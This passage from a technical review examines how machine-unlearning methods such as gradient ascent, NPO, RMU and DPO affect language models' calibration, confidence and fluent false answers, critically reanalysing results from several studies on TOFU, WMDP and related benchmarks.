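NPO's weight makes a difference in long runs. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple two-class model with nearly unrelated training examples, that the distance from the original parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. Because the weight never reaches zero, NPO slows the drift towards a single wrong answer but doesn't stop it.

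Gu and colleagues offer another explanation for the overconfidence they observed after NPO. In an appendix, they argue that when the answer becomes much less likely than in the original model, the loss is approximately $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log p$, where $p$ is the answer's probability, and so grows without bound, as it does for gradient ascent. This contradicts their own formula for the loss, given above. As $r$ shrinks, so does $r^{\beta}$, and the loss approaches $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 1$, which is zero. The table below compares the approximation with the formula for $\beta = 0.1$ and an answer whose original probability was close to 1.

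| Ratio $r$ | Gradient weight | NPO loss from the formula | Loss from the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 13.9 | 0 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.48 | 5.5 | 115 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.18 | 1.9 | 230 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.02 | 0.2 | 461 |

The loss is close to $2\log r$ only when $r$ is far above 1, where the model has become more likely to give the removed answer. Training minimizes the NPO loss, which cannot fall below zero, so the overconfidence that Gu and colleagues observed must have another cause. The shared gradient direction is a better candidate, since the weight stays close to 1 until the probability of the right answer is almost zero, and most of the squeezing has happened by then. The same appendix also correctly notes that a model can reduce $r$ by raising the logits of other tokens.

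### Objectives that aim elsewhere

Gradient ascent and NPO specify only what the model should stop saying. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls such methods divergence-based and contrasts them with convergence-based methods, which train the model towards a defined target.

Entropy maximization has the simplest target, equal probability for every token. On a four-option question, each option then gets 0.25 after rescaling, which is perfectly calibrated for a model that guesses. Such a model's confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the forgotten questions, which is reasonable if it knows nothing about any of them.

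Training can fail to reach an objective's optimum even when that optimum is good. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) compares two ways of training a softmax towards a fixed target distribution. The first weights the mismatch by the target's probabilities, and the second weights it by the model's own. Maximizing entropy is equivalent to the second with a uniform target. The paper proves that if the model gives one answer a probability of $1 - \varepsilon$, the gradient of the second objective is at most a constant times $\varepsilon \log(V/\varepsilon)$, where $V$ is the number of tokens. The gradient therefore almost vanishes when the model gives one answer nearly all the probability, as it does for a memorized fact.

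When a model gives one of four answers a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest equally among the other three, a step of entropy maximization lowers the top answer's logit by only 0.008 times the learning rate. Minimizing cross-entropy with a uniform target, which weights the log probabilities by the target instead of by the model's own probabilities, would lower it by 0.749 times the learning rate. Gradient ascent on the top answer's loss initially lowers it by only 0.001 times the learning rate, but its steps keep growing as that answer's probability falls, whereas the steps of entropy maximization approach zero as the probabilities become equal.

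This slow start may help explain a result from Zare Zade and colleagues, who combined several measures to score forgetting on TOFU from 0 to 100. Entropy maximization with ordinary training on the retain set scored 75 when the model had to forget 1% of the authors, 70 at 5% and 46 at 10%, while the model's general ability hardly changed. If the 10% run stopped well short of the optimum, the model may have kept much of its old confidence in the facts it was supposed to forget, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

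BLADE, the method of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, is designed to stop short of the optimum. This prevents needless damage but does not determine the answer options' relative probabilities. A model could spread its probability over several hundred tokens, giving option A 0.28% and each of the other three options 0.001%. Its entropy would be high, but its confidence in A would be 99% after the four options' probabilities were rescaled to sum to 100%.

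Zare Zade and colleagues use a different target, the output of a copy of the model with flattened attention. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. As they flattened it more, the copy became less certain of all tokens, but its certainty fell far more for factual tokens than for words such as "is" and "the". A model trained to imitate this copy should write fluent sentences with low certainty about the facts in them. On the 10% task this method scored 79 for forgetting, against 46 for entropy maximization.

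RMU's loss on the forget set measures only how far the activations at one layer are from a fixed random vector, so it sets no target for the output probabilities. RMU affects those probabilities indirectly, through the later layers, and the effect depends on the model and the vector. Dang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that this indirect effect lowers confidence. Because RMU pushes the activations for all forget-set text towards the same vector, one would also expect the model's answers to different forgotten questions to become more alike and its confidence to become unrelated to which answers are right, although the loss guarantees neither.

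"I don't know" tuning has the opposite effect on the softmax to gradient ascent. It raises the probability of a refusal and lowers every other logit by $\eta\, p_j$. The most likely answer's logit falls fastest, so the gaps between the answers narrow, but with small steps no answer overtakes another. Suppose the Wattenbach model starts with a refusal probability of 0.01, and the four places share the other 0.99 in their original proportions. After five steps at a learning rate of 1, the refusal probability is 0.68. Rantzau's share among the four places has fallen from 0.70 to 0.36, but it is still the largest.

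Gu and colleagues' results agree with this. On an 8-billion-parameter model, "I don't know" tuning combined with a term that protects retained answers left accuracy on WMDP-Bio at 70.70%, compared with 71.09% originally. Accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first, so these figures show that the ranking survived but not whether the model's confidence fell.

Tuning a model to refuse some questions can also damage its other abilities, because they share the same weights. When Zare Zade and colleagues tuned a model to refuse questions about 5% of the TOFU authors and used ordinary retain training to protect the rest, its general-ability score fell from 76 to 0. With the protective term used by Gu and colleagues, the score was 75.

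### Measured entropy and logits

Gu and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio and examined the probabilities of the first token of the reply, which determines the option chosen. They computed the entropy over the whole vocabulary, not just the option letters.

Entropy dropped sharply after gradient ascent and NPO. The ten highest logits showed a similar pattern, with very high values on a few tokens for the gradient-ascent family and lower, more even values for RMU and the original model. Entropy is the better evidence of confidence, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so high logits indicate confidence only when they are well above the rest.

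This pattern fits the derivation, since gradient ascent and NPO should sharpen the output while nothing in RMU's loss does. But the derivation doesn't explain why the favored tokens were often rare or irrelevant to the question, as Gu and colleagues report. On a single question with free logits, a token with a probability of one in a million gains almost nothing from a step and could never become the favorite. Something the calculation leaves out, most likely the shared weights, must have raised the probabilities of those tokens.

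The forget set for WMDP-Bio is plain biomedical text. Gu and colleagues had to convert it into questions for the unlearning methods that need them. Gradient ascent on the plain text does not directly lower the probability of the correct answer's letter. Any effect it has on the probabilities of the letters A to D comes through weights they share with other tokens.

The damage to these models makes the low entropy harder to interpret. On a separate test of world knowledge, the NPO model answered 53 questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original and 1,597 for the RMU model. The NPO model's score for following instructions also fell from 99% to zero. Its low entropy may therefore be a symptom of general collapse, and a gentler NPO run might not produce it. The TOFU results of Zare Zade and colleagues give this some support. With ordinary retain training, the forgetting score for gradient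 ascent fell from 69 when the model had to forget 1% of the authors to almost zero at 10%, while NPO stayed between 71 and 73. Their score is a harmonic mean that includes the entropy of the output tokens, so a model that repeats one word can score near zero even if it reveals nothing.

Most calibration studies measure confidence after rescaling the answer options' probabilities to sum to one, so low entropy over the whole vocabulary also doesn't determine the result. When the model's favored token is not one of the options, rescaling their tiny probabilities can produce either an even split or a strong preference. A model that is extremely confident in its first token can therefore appear quite unsure on a multiple-choice test. RMU's more even outputs don't show good calibration either, because calibration depends on how often the model's answers are right.

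## Calibration measured on multiple-choice questions

Shukla and Modi provide the most direct test of whether an unlearned model stays calibrated. They measured accuracy, ECE and Brier score on TOFU before and after unlearning, and concluded that calibration error stays low. Their results support this conclusion when the model has to forget 1% of the authors, but contradict it for three of their four unlearning methods at 5% and 10%.

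### The experiment

Shukla and Modi started from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on all 200 authors to get the *full model*, and on the retain set alone to get the retrained model. They then made the full model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, using each of four methods:

- gradient ascent;
- gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set;
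- NPO;
- DPO, in the form Maini and colleagues use for TOFU, where the preferred answer is a version of "I don't know" and the rejected answer is the true one.

The questions came from RELU, a 2024 benchmark that rewrites TOFU's questions with four options. Shukla and Modi shuffled the options and took the largest of the four rescaled probabilities as the confidence, so it is never below 0.25.

To save compute, the unlearning was run on a copy of the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, and only small added matrices were trained. These choices may have affected the results independently of the unlearning methods.

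### Calibration on the retained authors

The table shows ECE on the retain set, computed with ten bins.

| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Retrained | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.032 | 0.108 | 0.209 |
| Gradient difference | 0.026 | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| NPO | 0.029 | 0.083 | 0.101 |
| DPO | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.052 |

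After unlearning 1% of the authors, all four models have a slightly lower ECE than the full model. At 10%, gradient ascent has more than five times the full model's ECE, gradient difference more than three times and NPO more than twice, while DPO stays close to the full model. The increases are too large to be noise, since a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.02 by chance with 3,600 questions spread evenly over the bins. The number of bins doesn't explain them either, since gradient ascent scores 0.209 whether Shukla and Modi use 10, 20, 33 or 100 bins.

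At 1%, the evidence of self-knowledge goes beyond the low ECE, because the models became less confident as they lost knowledge. The full model answered 68% of the retained questions correctly, and the unlearned models answered only 57% to 59% correctly. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, so it was at least 0.64 in the full model and at most 0.62 in any of the unlearned ones. Confidence fell even though nobody had trained the models to be unsure about the retained authors. However, these averages don't show whether it fell most on the questions that the models could no longer answer.

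It is also unclear whether unlearning caused the loss. The model had to forget only two authors, yet its accuracy on the other 198 fell by about ten percentage points under each of four different objectives. Such similar losses suggest a common cause, and the 4-bit compression is an obvious candidate. Testing the full model after compression and before unlearning would settle this, but Shukla and Modi do not report that test.

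At 10%, ECE doesn't show whether the models are overconfident or underconfident. Shukla and Modi also plot reliability diagrams, which compare accuracy with confidence in each bin. They conclude that the models remain well calibrated at high confidence, while the deviations at low and middle confidence become more pronounced, but they don't say whether these deviations reflect overconfidence or underconfidence.

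After gradient ascent, the model must have been overconfident on average, because its accuracy on the retained authors was 23.5% and confidence is always at least 0.25. Its ECE is the same for any number of bins, which suggests that nearly all the error is overconfidence, since wider bins would otherwise have let opposite errors cancel. If so, average confidence was about 0.44 (accuracy of 0.235 plus ECE of 0.209), compared with at least 0.65 in the full model. Accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, and confidence fell by about half as much.

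The same reasoning doesn't work for the other methods. NPO's accuracy was 53%, but its average confidence could have been anywhere from 0.43 to 0.63. Reporting average confidence next to accuracy would have removed this uncertainty.

### Forgetting everything a little

The ECE figures for unlearning 5% and 10% of the authors come from models that did not forget selectively. The next table shows the share of questions the models answered correctly after unlearning 10%.

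| Model | Removed authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| Retrained | 58.6% | 63.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 20.6% | 23.5% |
| Gradient difference | 47.4% | 47.6% |
| NPO | 53.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 51.4% | 48.3% |

All four unlearned models did about as well on the removed authors as on the retained ones, and the same is true at 5%. Their higher ECE is therefore evidence of how calibration changes when a model is broadly damaged, and much weaker evidence of what happens when a model forgets some facts and keeps the rest.

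*Compared to What?* (2026), a study of how to check unlearning, deals with this problem by comparing models only at the first training step where accuracy on the forget set, accuracy on the retain set and the ability to predict ordinary text all fall within a fixed range. Gradient difference never reached that range on either of the study's two models, so its failure to forget selectively here is not unusual.

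In Shukla and Modi's data, gradient difference and DPO happened to leave the model with the same accuracy on the retained authors after the 10% removal, about 48%, but their ECEs were 0.133 and 0.052, respectively. The choice of objective therefore seems to affect calibration beyond its effect on accuracy. DPO also rewards a refusal, which according to the softmax calculation narrows the gaps between the other answers. This may have offset some overconfidence, but nobody has tested that explanation.

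### What the Brier score adds

After the 10% removal, the gradient ascent model had a Brier score of 0.841 on the retained authors, which is worse than the 0.75 it would get by assigning equal probability to all four options. The *pretrained model*, which is Llama before it was trained on TOFU, scored even worse, at about 1.15.

A model can beat 0.75 just by knowing how often it is right. Suppose its accuracy is $a$, and it gives every answer a confidence of exactly $a$, with the rest spread evenly over the other three options. Its ECE is zero, but its discrimination is no better than chance. Its Brier score is

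$$1 - a^2 - \frac{(1-a)^2}{3},$$

which is 0.75 when $a$ is 0.25. The table compares this constant-confidence score with the measured one on the retained authors at 10%.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.039 | 0.410 | 0.487 |
| Retrained | 0.038 | 0.478 | 0.548 |
| Gradient difference | 0.133 | 0.689 | 0.682 |
| NPO | 0.101 | 0.601 | 0.648 |
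| DPO | 0.052 | 0.648 | 0.678 |

The full and retrained models beat the constant-confidence score by 0.077 and 0.070, while the DPO model beats it by only 0.030. The DPO model's confidence matches its accuracy on average but is probably less useful for telling which answers are correct. This evidence is indirect, because a model can also improve its Brier score by dividing probability sensibly among the options it doesn't choose. AUROC would measure discrimination directly, but Shukla and Modi don't report it.

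In the table, ECE and the Brier score rank the methods differently. DPO has the lowest ECE of the unlearned models, but NPO has the best Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. At 1%, gradient ascent improved ECE on the retained authors from 0.040 to 0.032 but worsened the Brier score from 0.418 to 0.545. A developer who looked only at ECE would conclude that unlearning had slightly improved the model.

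### Two models that never saw the authors

The pretrained model answered about 26% of the retained questions correctly, roughly the level of chance, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.52. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was close to 0.78. A model can be extremely overconfident on this test about questions it can't answer.

Much of that confidence may have come from a preference for one answer letter rather than from anything about the authors. Shukla and Modi also report F1, which combines precision and recall and, when averaged over the four letters, is lower for a model that favors one of them. Guessing evenly among the letters gives an F1 of about 0.25, while always choosing the same letter gives the same accuracy but an F1 of about 0.10. The pretrained model scored about 0.14 on the retained questions, which suggests that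 it chose one letter most of the time. Its confidence of 0.78 would then mainly reflect that preference. Gradient ascent at 10% had an F1 of 0.155, so that model probably also favored one letter.

The retrained model never saw the removed authors, yet it answered 55% to 64% of the questions about them correctly. Its ECE on those questions was 0.067 when 5% of the authors were removed and 0.083 when 10% were. A perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.07 and 0.05 by chance on sets of these sizes, so the retrained model was close to calibrated on these questions. Fine-tuning on the other authors must have taught it how such questions usually work and how far to trust its guesses.

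Some of the questions are easy to guess. For example, one question is why the author Yigal Abramovitz is known for his humor literature. The wrong options are that he is known for intense psychological thrillers, dark and brooding poetry, and slapstick comedy in his novels. The right one is that he had a unique way of infusing humor into everyday situations. Two of the wrong options contradict the question, and all three share a sentence pattern that the right one lacks, so a reader who has never heard of Abramovitz would probably choose correctly.

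The test has little room to measure forgetting. With 10% of the authors removed, training on those authors raised accuracy by less than nine percentage points, from 58.6% for the retrained model to 67.2% for the full model. A model that unlearned them perfectly should still answer more than half of the questions correctly, and its confidence should also be above 50%.

All four unlearned models did worse than that at 10%. The only warning sign that *Compared to What?* found in every unlearned model was that it gave the right answer a far lower probability than a never-taught model does. The same effect could explain the low accuracy on the removed authors, but general damage explains it equally well, because accuracy on the retained authors also fell. Gradient ascent's 20.6%, slightly below chance, is also weak evidence of suppression, because if a model nearly always picks the same letter,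 its accuracy is roughly the share of questions for which that letter is right.

### Small forget sets

The 1% forget set contains only 40 questions, so its ECE figures are close to useless. The full model scored 0.174 on it, DPO and the retrained model both scored 0.212, and gradient ascent scored 0.266. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.16 on average if its 40 answers were spread evenly over the eight of the ten bins that confidence can reach on a four-option question. Using 100 bins instead of 10 raises the full model's ECE from 0.174 to 0.298, which Shukla and Modi correctly attribute to the small sample.

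The maximum calibration error is even less stable, because a single sparse bin can determine it. After DPO had removed 5% of the authors, the model's ECE on the forget set was 0.052, but its maximum calibration error was 0.710. On the much larger retain set, the retrained model's maximum error was 0.140 with 10 bins, 0.729 with 33 and 0.464 with 100.

The 10% forget set has about 400 questions and is more informative. Its ECE was 0.046 for DPO, 0.083 for the retrained model, 0.108 for NPO, 0.136 for gradient difference and 0.245 for gradient ascent. The unlearned models rank in the same order as on the retain set, as expected from methods that had similar effects on both sets of authors.

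### Good calibration and uninformative words

Shukla and Modi argue mainly that an unlearned model can be well calibrated and still choose its answers for bad reasons. They take this idea, called the *reliability paradox*, from Bihani and Rayz's 2024 study of text classifiers. To test it, they look for words that influenced the model's choice and are also statistically associated with an answer letter across the dataset.

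They find the influential words with *Integrated Gradients*. This method starts from an empty input, with every token's embedding set to zero, and moves in small steps to the real question. At each step it records how sensitive the chosen option's logit $F$ is to each token. If $x$ is the real input, $x'$ the empty one and $x_i$ the embedding of token $i$, that token's contribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

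Shukla and Modi keep the ten tokens with the largest contributions. For the statistical association they use *local mutual information*, which for a word $t$ and an answer letter $y$ is

$$\mathrm{LMI}(t, y) = p(t, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid t)}{p(y)}.$$

A word scores high for an answer letter when the word is common and the letter is more frequent than usual in questions containing that word. The top 5% of words for each letter make up that letter's list. A prediction counts as *shortcut-cued* if any of its ten influential tokens is on the list for the predicted letter.

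One example is a question about how the family background of Andres Santiago Cruz, another invented author, influenced his writing about parenting. The DPO model chose the right option, which mentions nurturing and caring. The analysis flagged "does" and "about" as shortcut words. Shukla and Modi object that the model relied on these rather than on the author's name or words such as "parenting".

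On the retain set, the share of shortcut-cued predictions was 85% in the full model and 92.5% after each of the four unlearning methods at 10%. Shukla and Modi take this as evidence that unlearning makes models rely more on shortcuts while their calibration error stays low.

The retrained model's results undermine this interpretation. That model's share was 90% at 10%, so most of the rise appears even without unlearning. At 5% its share was 92.5%, above the unlearned models' range of 87.5% to 90%.

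The differences are also very small in absolute terms. Every share Shukla and Modi report is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be if they had analyzed 40 predictions per model. In that case, the rise from 85% to 92.5% is from 34 predictions to 37, well within chance variation.

The measure is hard to interpret because one match among ten tokens is enough to count, and the pretrained model, which was guessing, already had a share of 80% to 85%. Shukla and Modi acknowledge that the absolute values mean little and rely on the change between models. They also shuffled the options, so a question word such as "does" should carry almost no information about which letter is right. Reliance on such words can't explain how the models answered half of the questions correctly.

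Their general point holds despite these objections, because calibration compares confidence only with accuracy. If a cue leads to the right answer 60% of the time, a model that always follows it with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The retrained model is better evidence of this than the word analysis. It had no facts about the removed authors to draw on, yet it answered more than half of the questions about them correctly and was close to calibrated. Good calibration on the retain set therefore doesn't establish that the model still knows the facts, because educated guessing could also produce it.

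### Is the miscalibration specific to unlearning?

Random damage to a model can also raise its ECE. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) studied *knowledge editing*, which changes a model's answer about a chosen fact. As a control, Anand added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, and tested it on MMLU, a broad set of four-option exam questions.

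| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 0.296 |
| Noise, moderate | 56.0% | 0.342 |
| Noise, stronger | 52.5% | 0.366 |
| Noise, strongest | 37.3% | 0.483 |
| 1,000 edits with MEMIT | 60.5% | 0.311 |
| 1,000 edits with gentle fine-tuning | 62.8% | 0.299 |

As the noise destroyed knowledge, confidence did not fall as much as accuracy. The strongest noise lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points and raised ECE by 0.187. Gradient ascent on TOFU lowered accuracy by 46 points and raised ECE by 0.170. The models and tests differ, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that the rise in ECE that Shukla and Modi reported needs no explanation specific to unlearning. Noise of the same strength would be a useful control in future studies of unlearned models.

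In the last row of the table, accuracy and ECE on MMLU were almost unchanged after 1,000 gentle edits. Anand then took facts that nobody had edited and gave the model passages that agreed or disagreed with its remembered answer. Anand measured confidence as the strength of the model's preference between the two answers, started with the questions the model was most confident about, gradually added the rest, and averaged the error rate along the way. That average rose by 0.107 after the edits and by only 0.005 after random noise of matched size. The model had lost much of its ability to tell good decisions from bad ones on unedited facts, and the calibration test on general knowledge did not detect the loss.

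### Direction of the error after knowledge editing

Knowledge editing seems to make models underconfident about edited facts, the opposite of gradient ascent's effect. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) edited facts in ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, such as changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian. They then measured the probability the models gave the new answer when completing a sentence. This measure doesn't use answer options, so the probabilities aren't rescaled.

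They report a signed version of ECE, which drops the absolute value and subtracts accuracy from confidence in each bin. Summed over all bins, it equals average confidence minus accuracy, so the choice of bins no longer matters. Positive values mean overconfidence. Shukla and Modi could have computed it from the same data to show whether the NPO and DPO models were overconfident or underconfident overall.

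With the editing methods ROME and IKE, most models became more underconfident when Hasegawa and colleagues reworded the prompt. The third method, MEND, often failed to change the fact, and its effect on confidence was inconsistent. The proposed explanation is that an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is the most probable one, so nothing raises its probability further to match the model's accuracy. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point, so it can sharpen the probabilities of wrong answers. Chat versions of the models were more overconfident before editing, and the underconfidence that editing introduced partly cancelled this.

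These results concern the edited facts. They don't show what happens to the model's confidence in unedited facts, which are the counterpart of the retain set in unlearning.

### Larger models

There is little evidence on larger models. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, unlearned facts about Harry Potter from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They measured ECEs of 0.144 and 0.077 on multiple-choice questions that included the option "Unknown". They used these figures to check and correct the confidence scale, but reported no separate ECE for the unlearned models. If unlearning shifts calibration in large models as it did in Llama-3.1-8B, a correction fitted to the original model may no longer hold afterwards, and changes in measured confidence would be harder to interpret as changes in knowledge.

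### A classifier whose confidence did not move

Unlearning can leave confidence on retained material intact, at least in a model much simpler than a language model. In *Delete and Retain*, Goel and Sridhar (2025) made a linear classifier that sorts documents by their word frequencies forget a whole category. They used the curvature of the training loss to calculate a single step that should bring the weights close to those of a classifier retrained without that category, and then disabled the category's output.

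Confidence was measured as a margin, the probability of the right category minus that of the most probable wrong category. The margin is positive only when the classifier is right, so it also reflects accuracy. Its distribution hardly changed on documents from the retained categories, where the largest difference between the cumulative distributions before and after unlearning was 0.0056. Accuracy on a collection of newsgroup posts was 93.2%, compared with 93.7% for the retrained classifier.

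A linear classifier is an easy case for unlearning because each category has its own weights and the training loss has a single minimum. One well-chosen step can therefore come close to the retrained solution. In a language model, facts about different authors share the same weights, and no comparable step is known. The result shows that unlearning doesn't inherently damage retained confidence, but not how to avoid that damage in a language model.

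The classifier behaved very differently on documents from the deleted category. It gave high confidence to the next-best category, which was usually also the one the retrained classifier chose. This is partly because Goel and Sridhar rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, as a multiple-choice test does, so the classifier cannot indicate that none of the categories fits. Its confidence is largely correct if the standard is matching a retrained model, even though it is confidently assigning the documents to the wrong category.

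## Wrong answers about related facts in open-ended questioning

On a multiple-choice test, a model always ends up with one of the options, whatever state it is in. On an open question, a model that has lost a related fact can fail in two very different ways. It may produce gibberish or text about something else, so the user can see that something is wrong. Or it may produce a *fluent falsehood*, a well-formed but untrue answer that gives the user no warning. Sun and colleagues' model produced a fluent falsehood when it placed the village of Rantzau in New York.

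After gradient ascent, a model can produce gibberish with high confidence, but readers would notice it and not act on it. Fluent false answers given with high confidence put users most at risk because they are harder to notice. Research using open-ended questions has mostly measured visible breakdown, such as gibberish, rather than these fluent errors.

### Harmless questions near harmful text

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. To get questions close to the forget set, they had a language model pick key terms out of each harmful passage and write a general-knowledge question about each term. For example, instructions for a pipe bomb led to a question about how farmers use potassium nitrate. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove unclear questions and any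 that a forget-set passage could help answer.

Ko and colleagues applied three methods to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. The forget set was 50 harmful samples on subjects such as drugs and weapons, and they trained until a judge model found no harmful answers left. The methods were

- gradient ascent, with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities on the retain set;
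- NPO, with ordinary training on the retain set;
- LLMU, which adds to gradient ascent and ordinary retain training a term that teaches the model to answer harmful requests with irrelevant text.

The RMU test used another open model, Zephyr-7B, in a published version that had unlearned hazardous biology. GPT-4o mini graded every answer from 1 to 10. Before unlearning, the answers to the key-term questions averaged 7.3 for Mistral and 7.8 for Zephyr, and none scored 1. The table shows the results after unlearning, with the middle column calculated from the published averages.

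| Method | Key-term questions scored 1 | Average score of the other key-term questions | Searched-for questions scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 75.2% | 6.1 | 89.4% |
| NPO | 31.7% | 4.9 | 82.3% |
| LLMU | 38.5% | 5.0 | 89.4% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 7.4 | 98.7% |

After RMU, almost half of the answers to the key-term questions got the lowest grade, but the rest were nearly as good as before unlearning. After NPO and LLMU, the answers above the lowest grade averaged only about 5, so these models also gave many mediocre answers. Any fluent falsehoods would probably be among the mediocre ones, but a single grade doesn't show whether an answer lost points for being false, garbled or incomplete.

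On the key-term questions, LLMU lowered average accuracy from 4.69 to 2.45 and average fluency from 4.75 to 3.08, each graded separately on a scale from 1 to 5. It was the only one of the four methods that lowered accuracy more than fluency. LLMU is therefore the method most likely to produce fluent wrong answers, although the averages can't show whether low accuracy and good fluency occurred in the same answers.

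### Searching for worse failures

The last column of the table comes from a search that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce outputs that earn a reward. Ko and colleagues trained a second language model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A clear question that drew gibberish or unrelated text earned the highest reward, and an unclear question earned none. A bonus for variety discouraged the second model from repeating one successful question. Ko and colleagues kept only questions that had earned the top reward, filtered them as before and removed near-duplicates, leaving between 75 and 350 questions for each method.

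The headline figures, 75.2% and 98.7%, are the highest values in their columns and come from different methods applied to different models. The 98.7% is the RMU model's failure rate on questions chosen because it had already failed on them. The 75.2% involved no such selection, but it was measured on questions built around terms from harmful text, after the most destructive of the four methods was applied. Neither figure measures how often the models fail on ordinary questions.

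The search also provides little evidence about fluent but false answers. A false answer that stayed on topic received less than the top reward, so the final set excluded any question that produced one.

Earlier in LLMU training, the model did much worse on questions found by the search than on typical ones. After 600 steps, 4% of the answers to harmful requests were still harmful. Answers to the key-term questions averaged 7.0, almost as high as before unlearning, but the search found questions whose answers averaged 1.3. By step 740, no harmful answers remained, but the key-term average had fallen to 3.4. Most of the decline in the key-term average therefore came while the method was removing the last few harmful answers.

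These experiments trained only small matrices added to the models. When Ko and colleagues used LLMU to update all of Mistral's weights, with a lower learning rate, between 21% and 24% of the key-term answers scored 1, depending on which model judged them. The damage also varied greatly from run to run. Adding the failures to the retain set didn't reliably repair them. Over three rounds of unlearning, the share of key-term answers scoring 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%.

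Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. On MMLU, the RMU model's score fell from 58.5% to 57.4% after unlearning, and the NPO model's rose by 0.1 points. A calibration study that uses only the probabilities of the answer letters could therefore miss a model's inability to write a coherent answer to a harmless question.

### What the failed answers look like

Most of the example outputs Ko and colleagues print are clearly broken. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the model trained with gradient ascent repeated "here" in various spellings. The NPO model often began well. For example, it started a correct definition of a lethal dose but then repeated "1. a" where the content should have been.

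Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes specific facts. In the NPO examples, the sentence patterns did survive, but the model produced garbled text in place of the missing fact rather than a false one. However, Ko and colleagues chose these examples from answers with the lowest grade, so the examples can't show how often the model makes a plausible error instead.

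LLMU's failures are different, as expected from a method that trains on irrelevant replies. When asked how to dispose of dangerous chemicals, the model generated the claim that the word "India" didn't exist in India until 1836. The reply is fluent and false, but it is unlikely to mislead the user because it doesn't appear to answer the question.

*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu et al., 2025) compared several methods on the same question about Evelyn Desmet, a removed TOFU author whose birthplace is Brussels. Gradient ascent with retain training produced a garbled line about a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth, and NPO with retain training produced "everybody." ULD, which subtracts the logits of a small helper model trained on the removed facts, produced the fluent but false answer that Desmet was born in London. This answer is especially misleading because nothing in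 it suggests that the model has lost the fact.

Tan and colleagues' own method reduces the model's attention to the words that carry the removed facts. A model unlearned this way answered "Nobody knows." GPT-4, acting as judge, found hallucinations in none of the model's answers to the original questions and in 5% to 7% of its answers to reworded or altered questions. But "Nobody knows" is itself false, because some people do have the information, whereas "I don't know" would have been true.

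Tan and colleagues report only accuracy and word overlap for the authors the model was meant to remember. Accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.56 after ULD and to 0.23 after plain gradient ascent. The ULD example suggests that ULD's errors, though fewer, could be more misleading than those from gradient ascent, but nobody has classified the errors.

### Losses on ordinary questions

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, give a better idea of the damage to questions that were not selected for failure. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten subject areas, and tested unlearned models on the removed passages, on other passages from the same area and on passages from different areas. The table shows the results on multiple-choice questions written from the passages, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unlearned with plain gradient ascent.

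| Passages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 61.4% | 52.1% | 4.97 times |
| Same subject area | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.49 times |
| Other subject areas | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.31 times |

*Perplexity* measures how improbable a model finds a text. A 3.49-fold increase means the typical token in the same-area passages had only about 29% of its former probability, yet accuracy on those passages fell by 3.6 percentage points. The increase shows that the model had become less likely to write the true text, but it does not show whether the model would write gibberish or a plausible error instead.

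The small loss of accuracy doesn't contradict the results of Ko and colleagues, because choosing an option is easier than composing an answer. But it does show that 75.2% and 98.7% shouldn't be read as the share of related knowledge that unlearning destroys. Studies also need to test each question both before and after unlearning. Su and colleagues' original model already got 42% of the same-area questions wrong, so most of the unlearned model's errors there probably predate unlearning.

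### Does training on false facts spread?

*Counterfactual training*, which trains a model on false substitutes for the removed facts, should produce fluent falsehoods about the removed person. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also produces falsehoods about unrelated subjects. They trained models to unlearn people from RWKU, then tested them on HaluEval, which contains general user queries with ChatGPT answers that people labeled as sound or hallucinated.

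To compare methods that forget different amounts, they divide the increase in hallucination by the loss of accuracy on the forget set:

$$C_h = \frac{\text{fall in the share free of hallucination}}{\text{fall in forget-set accuracy}}.$$

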